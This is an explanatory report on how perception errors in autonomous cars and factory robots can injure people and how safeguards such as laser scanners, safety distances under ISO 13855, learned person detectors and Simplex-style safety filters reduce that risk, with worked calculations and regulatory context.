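# Safeguards against misclassification in robots and autonomous cars

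## How a wrong label can injure someone, and where safeguards act

Autonomous cars and mobile robots identify what surrounds them using learned classifiers, which are programs trained on large sets of labelled examples. A classifier may sort the objects on a street into pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks, or distinguish a worker from a pallet in a warehouse aisle. The mistakes that matter most to people nearby are misclassification, in which the program gives a detected object the wrong label, such as "vehicle" for a person pushing a bicycle, and missed detection (a false negative), in which it fails to report an object that is there. Either mistake injures a person only if the machine then moves into them, and a safeguard can act at several points before that happens. A safeguard is any device, program, rule or person meant to prevent harm when the main system errs.

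### From a sensor reading to the brakes

A car's lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, so a person standing at the kerb appears as a small cluster of points. In a camera image, the same person is a patch of pixels. Detection separates the cluster or patch from the road and buildings and draws a box around it. Classification attaches a label. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer, describes the usual output as a box, a category such as pedestrian or truck, and a confidence, which estimates how likely the category is to be right. However, a neural network can return a wrong answer with high confidence (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*).

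Tracking links the boxes from successive readings into one history to estimate a person's speed and direction, which a single box does not show. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) describes a common method, the Kalman filter. On each pass, the filter predicts where each known object will be if its velocity stays the same (new position = old position + velocity × time step), pairs that prediction with a new box, and computes an estimate between the two, closer to the less uncertain one.

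Path prediction then extends each track several seconds into the future. The planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted paths, and the controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Some cars no longer work this way. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift towards single networks that turn sensor input into driving commands, as Tesla's software has done since 2024. The driverless taxi company Waymo uses an intermediate design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that still produces explicit objects and attributes. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering need not produce any label for a second program to check. A separate obstacle sensor, or a program that inspects the planned motion, can work with either design.

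### Missed, mislabelled or misplaced

Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, distinguish three kinds of perception error. The system can miss an object. It can detect the object but get its type wrong, such as by classifying a pedestrian as a waste bin. Or it can get the type right but the speed or distance wrong, so that a cyclist 15 m away appears to be 20 m away. Label-free detection, which registers that space is occupied without classifying the object, can help when a pedestrian is missed or mislabelled. An error in distance needs a different safeguard, usually a wider margin.

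Fränzle and Hein note that in poor visibility, detection rates often drop below two-thirds and classification accuracy easily falls below 90%. A car scans the scene many times a second, so it has more chances to detect what it missed, but fog that hides a person in one frame tends to hide them in the next.

However, most errors have little consequence. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared the output of perception systems with the annotations in two public driving datasets. For each missed or phantom object, they computed how hard the car would have had to brake or swerve. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. They chose those thresholds themselves and no car reacted to the errors, so the percentages are better for sorting errors than for estimating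 danger.

### What the label decides

A wrong label matters even when the car has detected the person, because the later steps use the label to fill in what the sensors have not measured.

The plainest danger of a wrong label is that the system mispredicts how something will move. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, while steering geometry restricts how a car can move sideways. Osterburg and colleagues therefore give each class its own noise settings in their tracker, and some of the trackers they review use a different motion model for each class. Their tracker also compares labels in its first pass at matching old tracks with new boxes, so a label that flips between readings can break a track. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows an example from recorded driving data in which the perception system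 labelled a pedestrian as a car. The pedestrian was waiting to cross less than 10 m from the recording car. The error matters because a motionless person at the kerb may be about to step out, while a motionless car at the roadside is probably parked.

In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes how the car's software used labels. The software gave most detected objects a goal based on their label, so a "vehicle" in a traffic lane would generally have the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also discarded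 its tracking history, so a person who had been walking for several seconds became an object with no known motion. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two nearly identical path predictors on real driving data. One received the classifier's full set of probabilities (say, 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist) and the other did not. Over three seconds, the average error of the best of five predicted paths was 0.63 m with the probabilities and 0.72 m without. The gain is modest, though an average over all road users may hide larger gains in ambiguous cases. The paper's simulated driving tests used data without class probabilities, so they cannot show how much the better predictions would improve driving.

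A label can also change how far ahead the software checks. In an example from Fränzle and Hein, a car needs to swerve into the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. Its software divides the road into a grid and requires that the lane have no pedestrian within 20 cells ahead, no car within 40 and no motorcycle within 60. If a motorcycle is 50 cells away and the classifier labels it a car, the check passes and the car pulls out in front of it. Another check in the same example tolerates wrong labels fairly well. To decide whether the car needs to go around something, the software tests only whether an obstacle of any type blocks the lane, so confusing a tyre with a rubbish container does not change the result.

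Finally, labels affect when a car yields. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but software that labels the bus an ordinary stopped vehicle will plan a path around it. The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars on November 9, 2026. Waymo cars had kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the software. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The regulator has not yet determined the causes, and a planning fault could produce the same behaviour as a wrong label.

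### How far a machine travels before it stops

In many of these cases the wrong label does its damage by using up time. A machine that starts to brake needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The machine covers v·t before it slows at all. After that it needs v/a seconds to stop and moves at half its original speed on average, which gives v²/(2a).

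For a car at 13 m/s (47 km/h), take a reaction time of 0.3 s, the value that Kaul and colleagues assume, and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the limit on automated braking in Uber's 2018 software:

d = 13 × 0.3 + 13²/(2 × 7) = 3.9 + 12.1 = 16.0 m

For a mobile robot at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, assume the same reaction time and a gentler 1.5 m/s²:

d = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 m

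These figures are the main components of the separation distance, the smallest distance between a person and a machine at which the machine can still stop in time. This distance is longer when the person is walking towards the machine.

If a wrong label delays the car's reaction to a person standing 16 m ahead by half a second, the car hits them at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). If the delay is a full second, the car reaches the person before the brakes act, still moving at 13 m/s. With a one-second delay, the robot needs 2.7 m to stop instead of 1.2 m.

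### Where safeguards act

The safeguard closest to the classifier is the monitor, a program that watches the main system while it runs and raises an alarm when its output looks wrong. One monitor in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues checks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing in successive video frames, as real objects should not. Deciding what to do after an alarm is harder than detecting the problem. The default responses are to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway.

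A backup detector is a second, usually simpler, obstacle detector that works beside the classifier and does not rely on the main system's output. On a factory robot it can be a laser scanner. The robot compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser senses, and stops if the gap is too small, whatever the obstacle is. In a car, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts an imminent collision, can do the same job if it has its own detector. Ferreira and colleagues caution that simple sensors are good at catching geometric errors, such as a missed object, but cannot adequately check a label. A backup also doesn't help much against a shared failure, in which one cause, such as darkness or dirt, defeats several safeguards at once.

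After the main system plans a motion, a safety filter checks it and replaces it if it could lead to a collision. Waymo describes a layer of this general type, a separate onboard program that verifies the paths its learned driving model generates. Any such filter needs the locations of obstacles. If it gets them only from the main system, it can't account for a person the detector missed.

Limits on speed and force apply regardless of the classifier's output. Halving the car's speed to 6.5 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 16.0 m to 5.0 m, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. Speed caps outside schools use this effect. For a robot arm that shares a bench with a worker, a cap on contact force can reduce the injury if the arm hits the worker.

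A human supervisor can step in from the driver's seat or from a remote office. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. No crash followed, but the worker's answer had caused the stopped car to proceed.

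### Stopping too often, or too late

Each of these safeguards needs a threshold for acting, and a low threshold produces false alarms, which are reports of hazards that are not there. Ferreira and colleagues judge it too conservative for a car to stop for everything its laser senses, because a pedestrian ahead requires a full stop while a moving vehicle may require only a slight slowdown. In data from Kaul and colleagues, one tracker reported a nonexistent object roughly 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The car would not have needed to brake hard at any moment, but they calculated that responding to the object would have reduced its speed by a total of 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

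Delaying braking until a hazard is confirmed leaves less distance to stop. Uber's developers, worried about false alarms, had the software hold back emergency braking for one second while it verified the hazard. At 13 m/s, a car travels 13 m in that second.

Shah and colleagues tested the trade-off between progress and safety in simulation by changing how much uncertainty the planner allowed for around other vehicles. When they cut the predicted covariance (a measure of spread) to a quarter, the car's progress rose from 60% to 70% of an expert driver's, and its time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. However, the error margins overlap, and raising the uncertainty above its default did not lengthen the time to collision, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but does not measure it reliably. Fränzle and Hein propose that designers first set an acceptable rate of wrongly permitting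 a dangerous manoeuvre, then write the check to permit as many safe manoeuvres as possible within that rate.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on whether safeguards prevent injuries comes from several kinds of sources. Calculations like the ones above give the distance a machine needs, but they are only as accurate as the reaction time and deceleration used. A mathematical proof can establish that a filter never permits a collision if the sensors and brakes behave as the proof assumes. Simulations can replay a rare event thousands of times, but simulated sensors may not fail the way real ones do. Track tests use real sensors and brakes, but they use a dummy as the pedestrian and cover few scenarios. Developers' documents describe only the safeguards that a company has chosen to make public.

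Investigators can reconstruct an accident closely enough to establish which safeguard failed to act and why. But they rarely investigate collisions that were avoided, so their findings cannot show how often safeguards succeed. Injury statistics give rates for real roads and workplaces, but they seldom include whether a wrong label contributed.

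## Safety distances for workers near robots

Factories mainly use calculated safety distances to keep workers clear of robots. A light curtain or laser scanner stops a robot when anything enters a zone around it, and an international standard provides a formula for how far the zone must extend. This does not involve a classifier, so the robot stops even if its vision software mistakes an approaching worker for a pallet or misses them. However, the method takes up floor space and production time, and several research groups are trying to replace it with learned person detectors.

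### Stopping for anything that enters

A light curtain consists of two posts with a row of parallel infrared beams between them. When something blocks a beam, the curtain switches off its output signal and the robot brakes. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat, fan-shaped area a little above the floor and times the reflections, as a car's lidar does. An installer marks out part of that area as the protective field, and the robot stops if the scanner detects any object there. Some installations add a wider warning field, where an object only slows the robot down.

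This label-free detection protects a mislabelled worker only if the stop signal reaches the brakes without passing through the vision software. Because the detection doesn't distinguish people from objects, it also stops the robot for a passing trolley.

### Where the protective field begins

A worker who crosses the edge of the field keeps walking while the robot slows down, so the edge has to lie some way out from the robot. The standard for this distance is ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

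S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres. It may never be less than 100 mm.
- K is the speed of approach: 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a moving hand or arm.
- T is the time in seconds between detection and standstill. It combines the response time of the safety devices, the stopping time of the machine and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T must use the highest of ten readings.
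- DDS is the reaching distance, meaning how far part of a body can get past the edge of the field before the sensor responds. A person might reach over, through or under the field, and the largest of these distances counts.
- Z is an allowance for the particular installation, covering such things as measurement error and brakes that lose torque.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, works an example. A sensor above a robot watches a cylinder of space around it. The robot stops 0.3 s after detection, and the sensor may misplace a person by 50 mm. The smallest object that it reliably detects is 55 mm across, which is fine enough to catch an upper arm but not a forearm. For a sensor of this resolution, the standard sets the reaching distance at 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm, about the length of a forearm with the hand stretched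 out. The allowance Z is the 50 mm position error plus the 55 mm object size, so

S = (1,600 × 0.3) + 388 + (50 + 55) = 480 + 388 + 105 = 973 mm

A slightly coarser sensor needs far more room. If the smallest detectable object is 70 mm, the sensor may miss a whole arm, so the reaching distance rises to 850 mm and S becomes 1,450 mm. At 200 mm, S is 1,580 mm. In all three cases the worker's walking accounts for only 480 mm, and the rest allows for what the sensor can't detect or can't locate exactly.

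K is an assumption about how fast people move. DGUV's research institute tested it by tracking twenty people as they did an assembly task at a real turntable beside a virtual robot, in two runs of 20 work cycles each. The results supported both the walking speed and the hand speed in the standard for people doing a routine task. A person running at 3 m/s covers 0.9 m in 0.3 s, nearly twice the distance the formula allows for.

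### When the robot moves as well

If the field surrounds everything the robot can reach, only the person's movement matters. But some robots share their working space with people, and then the gap closes from both sides. In speed and separation monitoring, a controller keeps measuring the distance between person and robot and stops the robot when the gap becomes too small. The minimum distance is

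S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + B + C

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time and t_s the robot's stopping time. B is the distance the robot covers while braking, and C is the sum of the allowances for body size, reach and measurement error. The person moves during both the reaction and the braking, while the robot moves at full speed only during the reaction.

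Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop:

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + C = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + C = 0.89 m + C

ISO 13855:2024 reaches the same figure by a different route. For a hazard that moves, it adds a term SM to the basic formula, which Pilz gives as

SM = v0 × T − (d/2) × tm² + (a/2) × t²

where v0 is the robot's initial speed, d its deceleration, tm the braking time, a any acceleration that the robot might still make before it responds, and t the response time of the safety control system. A robot that stops from 1 m/s in 0.3 s decelerates at 3.33 m/s². With no further acceleration, SM = 1 × 0.4 − 1.67 × 0.09 = 0.25 m, which equals the 0.10 m of reaction travel plus the 0.15 m of braking. The allowances from DGUV's 70 mm sensor (850 mm of reach and 120 mm of uncertainty) would raise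 the total from 0.89 m to 1.86 m.

Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) ran an early version of this method at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring in a Human*. They placed two laser scanners on opposite sides of a robot that hung from an overhead rail. The scanners were about 0.4 m above the floor, below the robot's travel, so the software could treat anything that moved in their plane as an object to avoid. The software grouped the laser points into legs and the legs into people, but the robot would have stopped for a cart as well. The testbed was a research prototype without safety approval.

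The formula being discussed at the time ignored the direction in which people walked, so the robot stayed still while a person was leaving and restarted only when the gap was wide enough. Szabo and colleagues could also choose between a fixed worst-case speed for the person and the speed that the scanners measured. Using measured speeds saves space, but a person can speed up after the measurement. For a worker who is standing still, the formula above with v_p = 0 gives a distance of only 0.25 m plus allowances. If that worker then sets off towards the robot, accelerating at 2 m/s², they cover another 0.16 m before it stops. A controller that uses measured speeds therefore needs a margin for sudden movement.

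### If the robot touches someone anyway

Some robots limit how hard they can hit, which gives people some protection even if every sensor misses them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists the force and pressure that each part of the body can tolerate, and the robot must move slowly enough to stay below those values.

A simple model shows why speed matters so much. Treat the struck body part as a spring with stiffness k, fixed in place, and give the moving part of the robot an effective mass m. At the moment of greatest compression the spring has absorbed all the kinetic energy, so F²/(2k) = mv²/2, and the peak force is

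F = v × √(mk)

With an assumed mass of 10 kg and stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the impact force is 500 N at 1 m/s and 50 N at 0.1 m/s. These figures are for a free impact. If the robot traps a hand against a table, the motors keep pressing until the controller detects the resistance, so the force depends on how quickly it does.

Designers measure collision forces on the real robot. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, drove a lightweight KUKA robot arm into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds, with the arm set to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 Nm. They then derived a top speed for each part of the body: 50 mm/s near the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, arms and chest, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. These limits apply only to this robot, tool and task. A sharper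 tool, for example, raises the pressure at the same force.

At 50 mm/s, the arm moves at 1/32 of its top speed in the same experiment (1.6 m/s), so a factory has good reason to slow it only when somebody is near. That again requires detecting people. Bricher and Müller note that most large industrial robots have no force-limiting sensors and depend entirely on the distance between robot and worker.

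### Where the calculations fail

The formulas are sound when a person enters through the field, the sensor detects them at the field's edge, and the robot stops within the time T. Most of the known weaknesses concern the first two of these assumptions.

A person can pass beneath a sensor's detection field, which can't extend to the floor because the sensor would report the floor as an obstacle. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of 300 mm. DGUV's institute asked 43 school pupils aged 14 or over, the smallest people the standard covers, to crawl under an invisible field. At 300 mm, 41 managed it. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 did, and at 200 mm only one did. The current edition limits the gap to 200 mm for detecting whole-body access and permits 300 mm only where a risk assessment shows that it is adequate. People can also lean over a field, and DGUV advises planning for a reach of up to 1,200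 mm over a horizontal one.

Sensors have blind spots too. Szabo and colleagues found that one person could hide another from the scanners. They had a program to detect such shadows but had not yet connected it to the robot's controller. Their system also recorded the fixed objects in the room at the start and ignored those areas afterwards. If someone later moved a piece of equipment, a person could enter undetected through the space where it had stood. An overhead sensor can't see beneath a large object that juts into its view, so DGUV's example extends the monitored zone upwards in a cone to the sensor and treats anything in the cone as an intrusion.

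Some installations briefly suspend protection on purpose, which engineers call muting. Where a conveyor carries pallets through a light curtain, extra sensors recognise an approaching pallet and suspend the curtain while the pallet passes. A worker who walks in close beside the pallet may not trigger a stop. The muting sensors in effect classify what is approaching, usually by its size and timing, so a misclassification can defeat the curtain even though the curtain itself does not classify objects.

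Finally, a person may already be inside the robot's cell. A light curtain detects people only as they cross it, so it cannot detect someone standing between it and the robot. Many robots therefore stay stopped until someone presses a restart button, which is safe only if that person can see the whole cell. In 2023, a man in South Korea died while working within a robot's reach. Some warehouses give workers who enter robot areas vests that the robots can detect.

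Workers may also come to treat the safeguard as a nuisance. In DGUV's studies, cautious people kept extra distance from the field, while others accepted violations that reduced their production only slightly. Participants set off a spherical field significantly less often than a box-shaped one, because it took up less space and had no corners in their way. A warning zone also helped, but floor markings alone did not help much, probably because people could not judge where an invisible field was at arm height.

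### Detectors that tell people from vehicles

Learned detectors are in demand because they could prevent stops that protect nobody. In *PROTECT*, a joint project of two Fraunhofer institutes, researchers are building a camera system for a production cell in which people and automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that carry goods) move around a robot arm. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the arm runs at full speed when people are in the outermost of three zones, slows when someone enters the middle zone, and stops when someone enters the innermost. It does not slow or stop for a cart in any zone, on the reasoning that a collision between the arm and a cart would hurt nobody.

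This design makes safety depend heavily on the label again. If the detector misclassifies a worker as a cart, the arm continues at full speed, whereas a laser scanner would have stopped it. Fraunhofer adds a second layer, conventional motion detection without machine learning, to catch people the learned detector does not recognise, such as someone in protective clothing. This should help with missed detections, but it can't detect a worker who stands still. Carts move too, so the system must still distinguish the movements that the robot may ignore. The researchers presented the project to manufacturers and certification bodies at the end of 2025 and asked for feedback, because the safety of AI components remains an open question.

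Bricher and Müller measured how much time such a detector could save. Their robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A colour and depth camera filmed the person, and one of four deep-learning methods located them in the image. Two methods located the whole body, by a box around it or by its outline. The other two located body parts, either as joints or as regions such as the head and upper arm. When a person came closer than the required distance, the arm slowed to the speed allowed for contact but did not stop.

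| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 24.84 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 25.60 s |
| Joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 22.81 s |
| Regions of the body | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 22.78 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 26.98 s |
| No person detection, always slow | – | – | 35.08 s |

The best method took about 16% less time than the laser scanner and 35% less than a robot that always moved slowly. It also had the longest delay, so faster processing might save more time. Part of the gain probably comes from higher speed limits for some body parts. With the scanner, the arm slowed to 50 mm/s, the strictest limit, whenever someone was near, whereas a detector that can tell a thigh from a head can allow 200 mm/s near the thigh. The two whole-body methods, which can't make that distinction,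 saved only 1.4 to 2.1 seconds.

The detectors also missed people. In separate accuracy tests, the method that draws a box around a person found nobody in 7% of samples while someone lifted boxes 3.5 m from the camera. The region method failed to detect the left forearm in 41% of samples when a seated person stretched out their arms at 5.5 m. The method that traces a person's outline had no misses in the tests, but it was the slowest of the four at the screwing task. Bricher and Müller call their framework "not a certified or deployable safety system" and caution that they used one test subject, one task, ten repetitions per method and no formal statistical testing. The experiment gives a fair idea of the time at stake, but it was not designed to show that the robot would not hurt anyone.

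### From missed frames to failures per hour

A learned detector would have to meet a reliability requirement before it could replace a scanner. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Functions that stop a robot commonly have to reach level d, which means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. At the highest failure rate in that range, a function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 114 years.

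Tests on images instead measure the share of people that a detector misses. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, tries to convert one measure into the other. It describes the development of a detector for the same kind of cell as in PROTECT. The team collected 2,520 frames with 7,532 marked people, including many hard cases such as people behind boxes or in full protective suits. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. Because the team chose difficult images, this figure does not estimate the miss rate on an ordinary day.

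They set themselves the target of performance level b, which is easier than d and requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. One frame plainly falls short. But a camera takes many frames, and if each gives an independent chance of detection, the probability of missing a person nine times in a row is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

That number is smaller than 10⁻⁵, and Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine frames would satisfy the requirement if the misses were independent.

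This argument has two problems. The first is that a probability per sequence of nine frames can't be compared directly with a limit per hour. Suppose that a worker enters the zone ten times an hour and the detector gets nine frames each time. The expected rate is then 10 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, four times the limit for level b and 40 times the limit for level d. Using twelve frames would bring the rate below the limit for level d. At ten frames a second, though, twelve frames take 1.2 s, and the separation distance has to include the 1.9 m that a person walks in that time.

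The second, more serious problem, which Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge, is that the misses are not independent. Their detector had difficulty recognizing people who were partly hidden, in unusual poses or unexpectedly dressed, and these conditions persist from frame to frame. They propose using several cameras at different angles, more varied training data and motion detection. Each should reduce the number of misses, but none yields a failure rate that can simply be multiplied.

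A larger test couldn't easily settle the matter either. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, testers would need about three million hours of representative operation with no such failure, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. That would take one robot 342 years of continuous operation, or a hundred robots about three and a half years. The 2,520 frames in the Fraunhofer test amount to roughly four minutes at ten frames a second. Even 1,000 independent frames with no misses would only rule out a miss rate above 0.3% per frame.

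Manufacturers calculate a laser scanner's failure rate instead of testing the device for 342 years. The calculation uses the reliability of the components, the share of faults that the device's own checks can find, and the chance that one cause disables duplicate circuits. This works because an engineer can define what the scanner must detect (an object of a given size and reflectivity) and can treat a failure to detect it as a component fault. But a learned detector can miss a crouching worker even when every component works. The calculation for level d covers the computer that runs the detector but not errors of this kind, which are the most likely way for the detector to fail.

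### What standards and law require

The standards don't yet give a method for closing this gap. Kurzidem and colleagues list the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which sets safety requirements for industrial robots, among the documents that apply to their detector. They find that the machinery standards hold learned software to the same requirements as conventional software but offer little guidance on how to meet them. For the detector's target, they drew on IEC TS 62998, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. Its planned replacement as a full standard, IEC 62998-1, is still a draft. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to deal directly with AI in safety functions, was also unfinished when they wrote. They borrowed their development process from a specification for road vehicles instead.

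The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots but excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's separate approval rules. Its definition of a safety component includes software. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves.

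This wording may not cover a person detector, since most detectors stop learning before they leave the factory. One certification company, Intertek, reads the term broadly in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, saying that a model with fixed parameters may count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on November 11, 2026, reports that the editors had still not agreed on the part about AI safety functions. The four chapters that the Commission has released cover cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines.

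The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) instruct assessors to examine only the embedded learning system under this procedure, not the complete machine. But how much a detector's delay matters depends on the robot's speed and brakes, as the formulas above show. The manufacturer remains responsible for combining the learning system and the machine correctly.

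An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 removed machinery from the direct requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which would have imposed a second set of duties on the same detectors. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by August 2, 2028.

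Opinions differ on whether this change harms workers. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's association, welcomes the end of double assessment and estimates that it will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI now does jobs that mechanical guards used to do. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, takes a middle position, saying that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

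Timing is the more immediate difficulty, because independent bodies may have to assess learned safety functions for up to a year and a half after January 2027 before the detailed AI requirements exist. The regulation's general safety requirements apply throughout, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. IBF Solutions reports that EN 18286 was the first of these standards to receive official recognition, in October 2026. It covers a company's quality management and sets no limit on how many people a detector may miss.

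A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a sensor that measures range without classifying objects. DGUV's guidance of January 2026 covers 3D laser scanners and stereo cameras that monitor a volume of space instead of a flat field. The product standards for these devices specify test pieces, with a maximum diameter of 200 mm for detecting a body. An assessor can place such an object in the zone and check whether the robot stops, without relying on a learned model of what a person looks like. These sensors still have blind spots and need the safety distances calculated above. Because they don't classify objects, they also can't let a cart pass while stopping the robot for a worker.

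## Mathematical guarantees from filters that override unsafe motion

A protective field stops a robot whenever anything enters it. A car in traffic can't work that way because something is nearly always close to it, but it can use a safety filter, which overrides only planned motions that could lead to a collision. For some of these filters, engineers can prove that no collision will happen whatever motion the planner outputs. However, the proofs assume that the positions and speeds of nearby objects are correct, and in most machines those figures come from the same perception software that mislabels or misses people.

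Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review the main designs in *The Safety Filter* and find that they all share one principle. The filter always keeps a fallback available, such as braking to a halt, and blocks any command after which the fallback might no longer work. This is stricter than blocking only commands that cause an immediate crash. For example, a drone flying towards a wall too fast to stop is already in an unsafe state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

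### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network, with one that is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the capable one would lead the machine into danger.

The computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a sorting program (Sha, 2008, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*). Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified program stops the fast one from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

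Steering commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is "correct". Sha proposes accepting any command that leaves the machine in a state the simple controller can still handle. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can fly it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. A car's backup controller, for example, might only be able to stop the car.

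*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a rule for switching to a backup controller. The decision module computes where the machine would be one time step after the requested command, then simulates the backup controller from there. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays within the safety limits and ends in a state that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup.

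For example, a warehouse robot might move at 1.5 m/s, brake at 1.5 m/s² and check its commands every 0.1 s. It travels 0.15 m in one more step and then needs 0.75 m to stop, so the module accepts the command only if the robot has at least 0.90 m of free space. With an obstacle 0.95 m ahead, the module accepts. One step later the gap is 0.80 m, so it refuses, and the robot brakes to a halt 0.05 m from the obstacle. The robot has room to stop because the previous check had already simulated this braking. The general proof applies the same reasoning to every step. If the backup can keep the machine safe at the start, and the module accepts only commands that preserve this ability, the machine stays safe.

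Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Researchers disagree about how smoothly Simplex designs run. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power, partly because other safety filters tend to chatter, or switch on and off rapidly. Hsu and colleagues find that abrupt switching causes chatter when the planner keeps commanding motion towards the limit.

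Simplex protects against a bad controller, but its decision module relies on a detector to locate obstacles. If the detector misses a person 0.8 m ahead and reports only the shelf 4 m away, the module simulates a stop in front of the shelf and accepts the command. An extension called Perception Simplex therefore applies the same pairing to obstacle detection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) develops this extension further.

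### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Simplex either accepts a command or discards it. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

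dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The margin h may then shrink quickly when it is large, must shrink slowly when it is small, and may not shrink at all at zero. Under this condition h(t) is always at least h(0) × e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so a machine that starts inside the safe region stays there.

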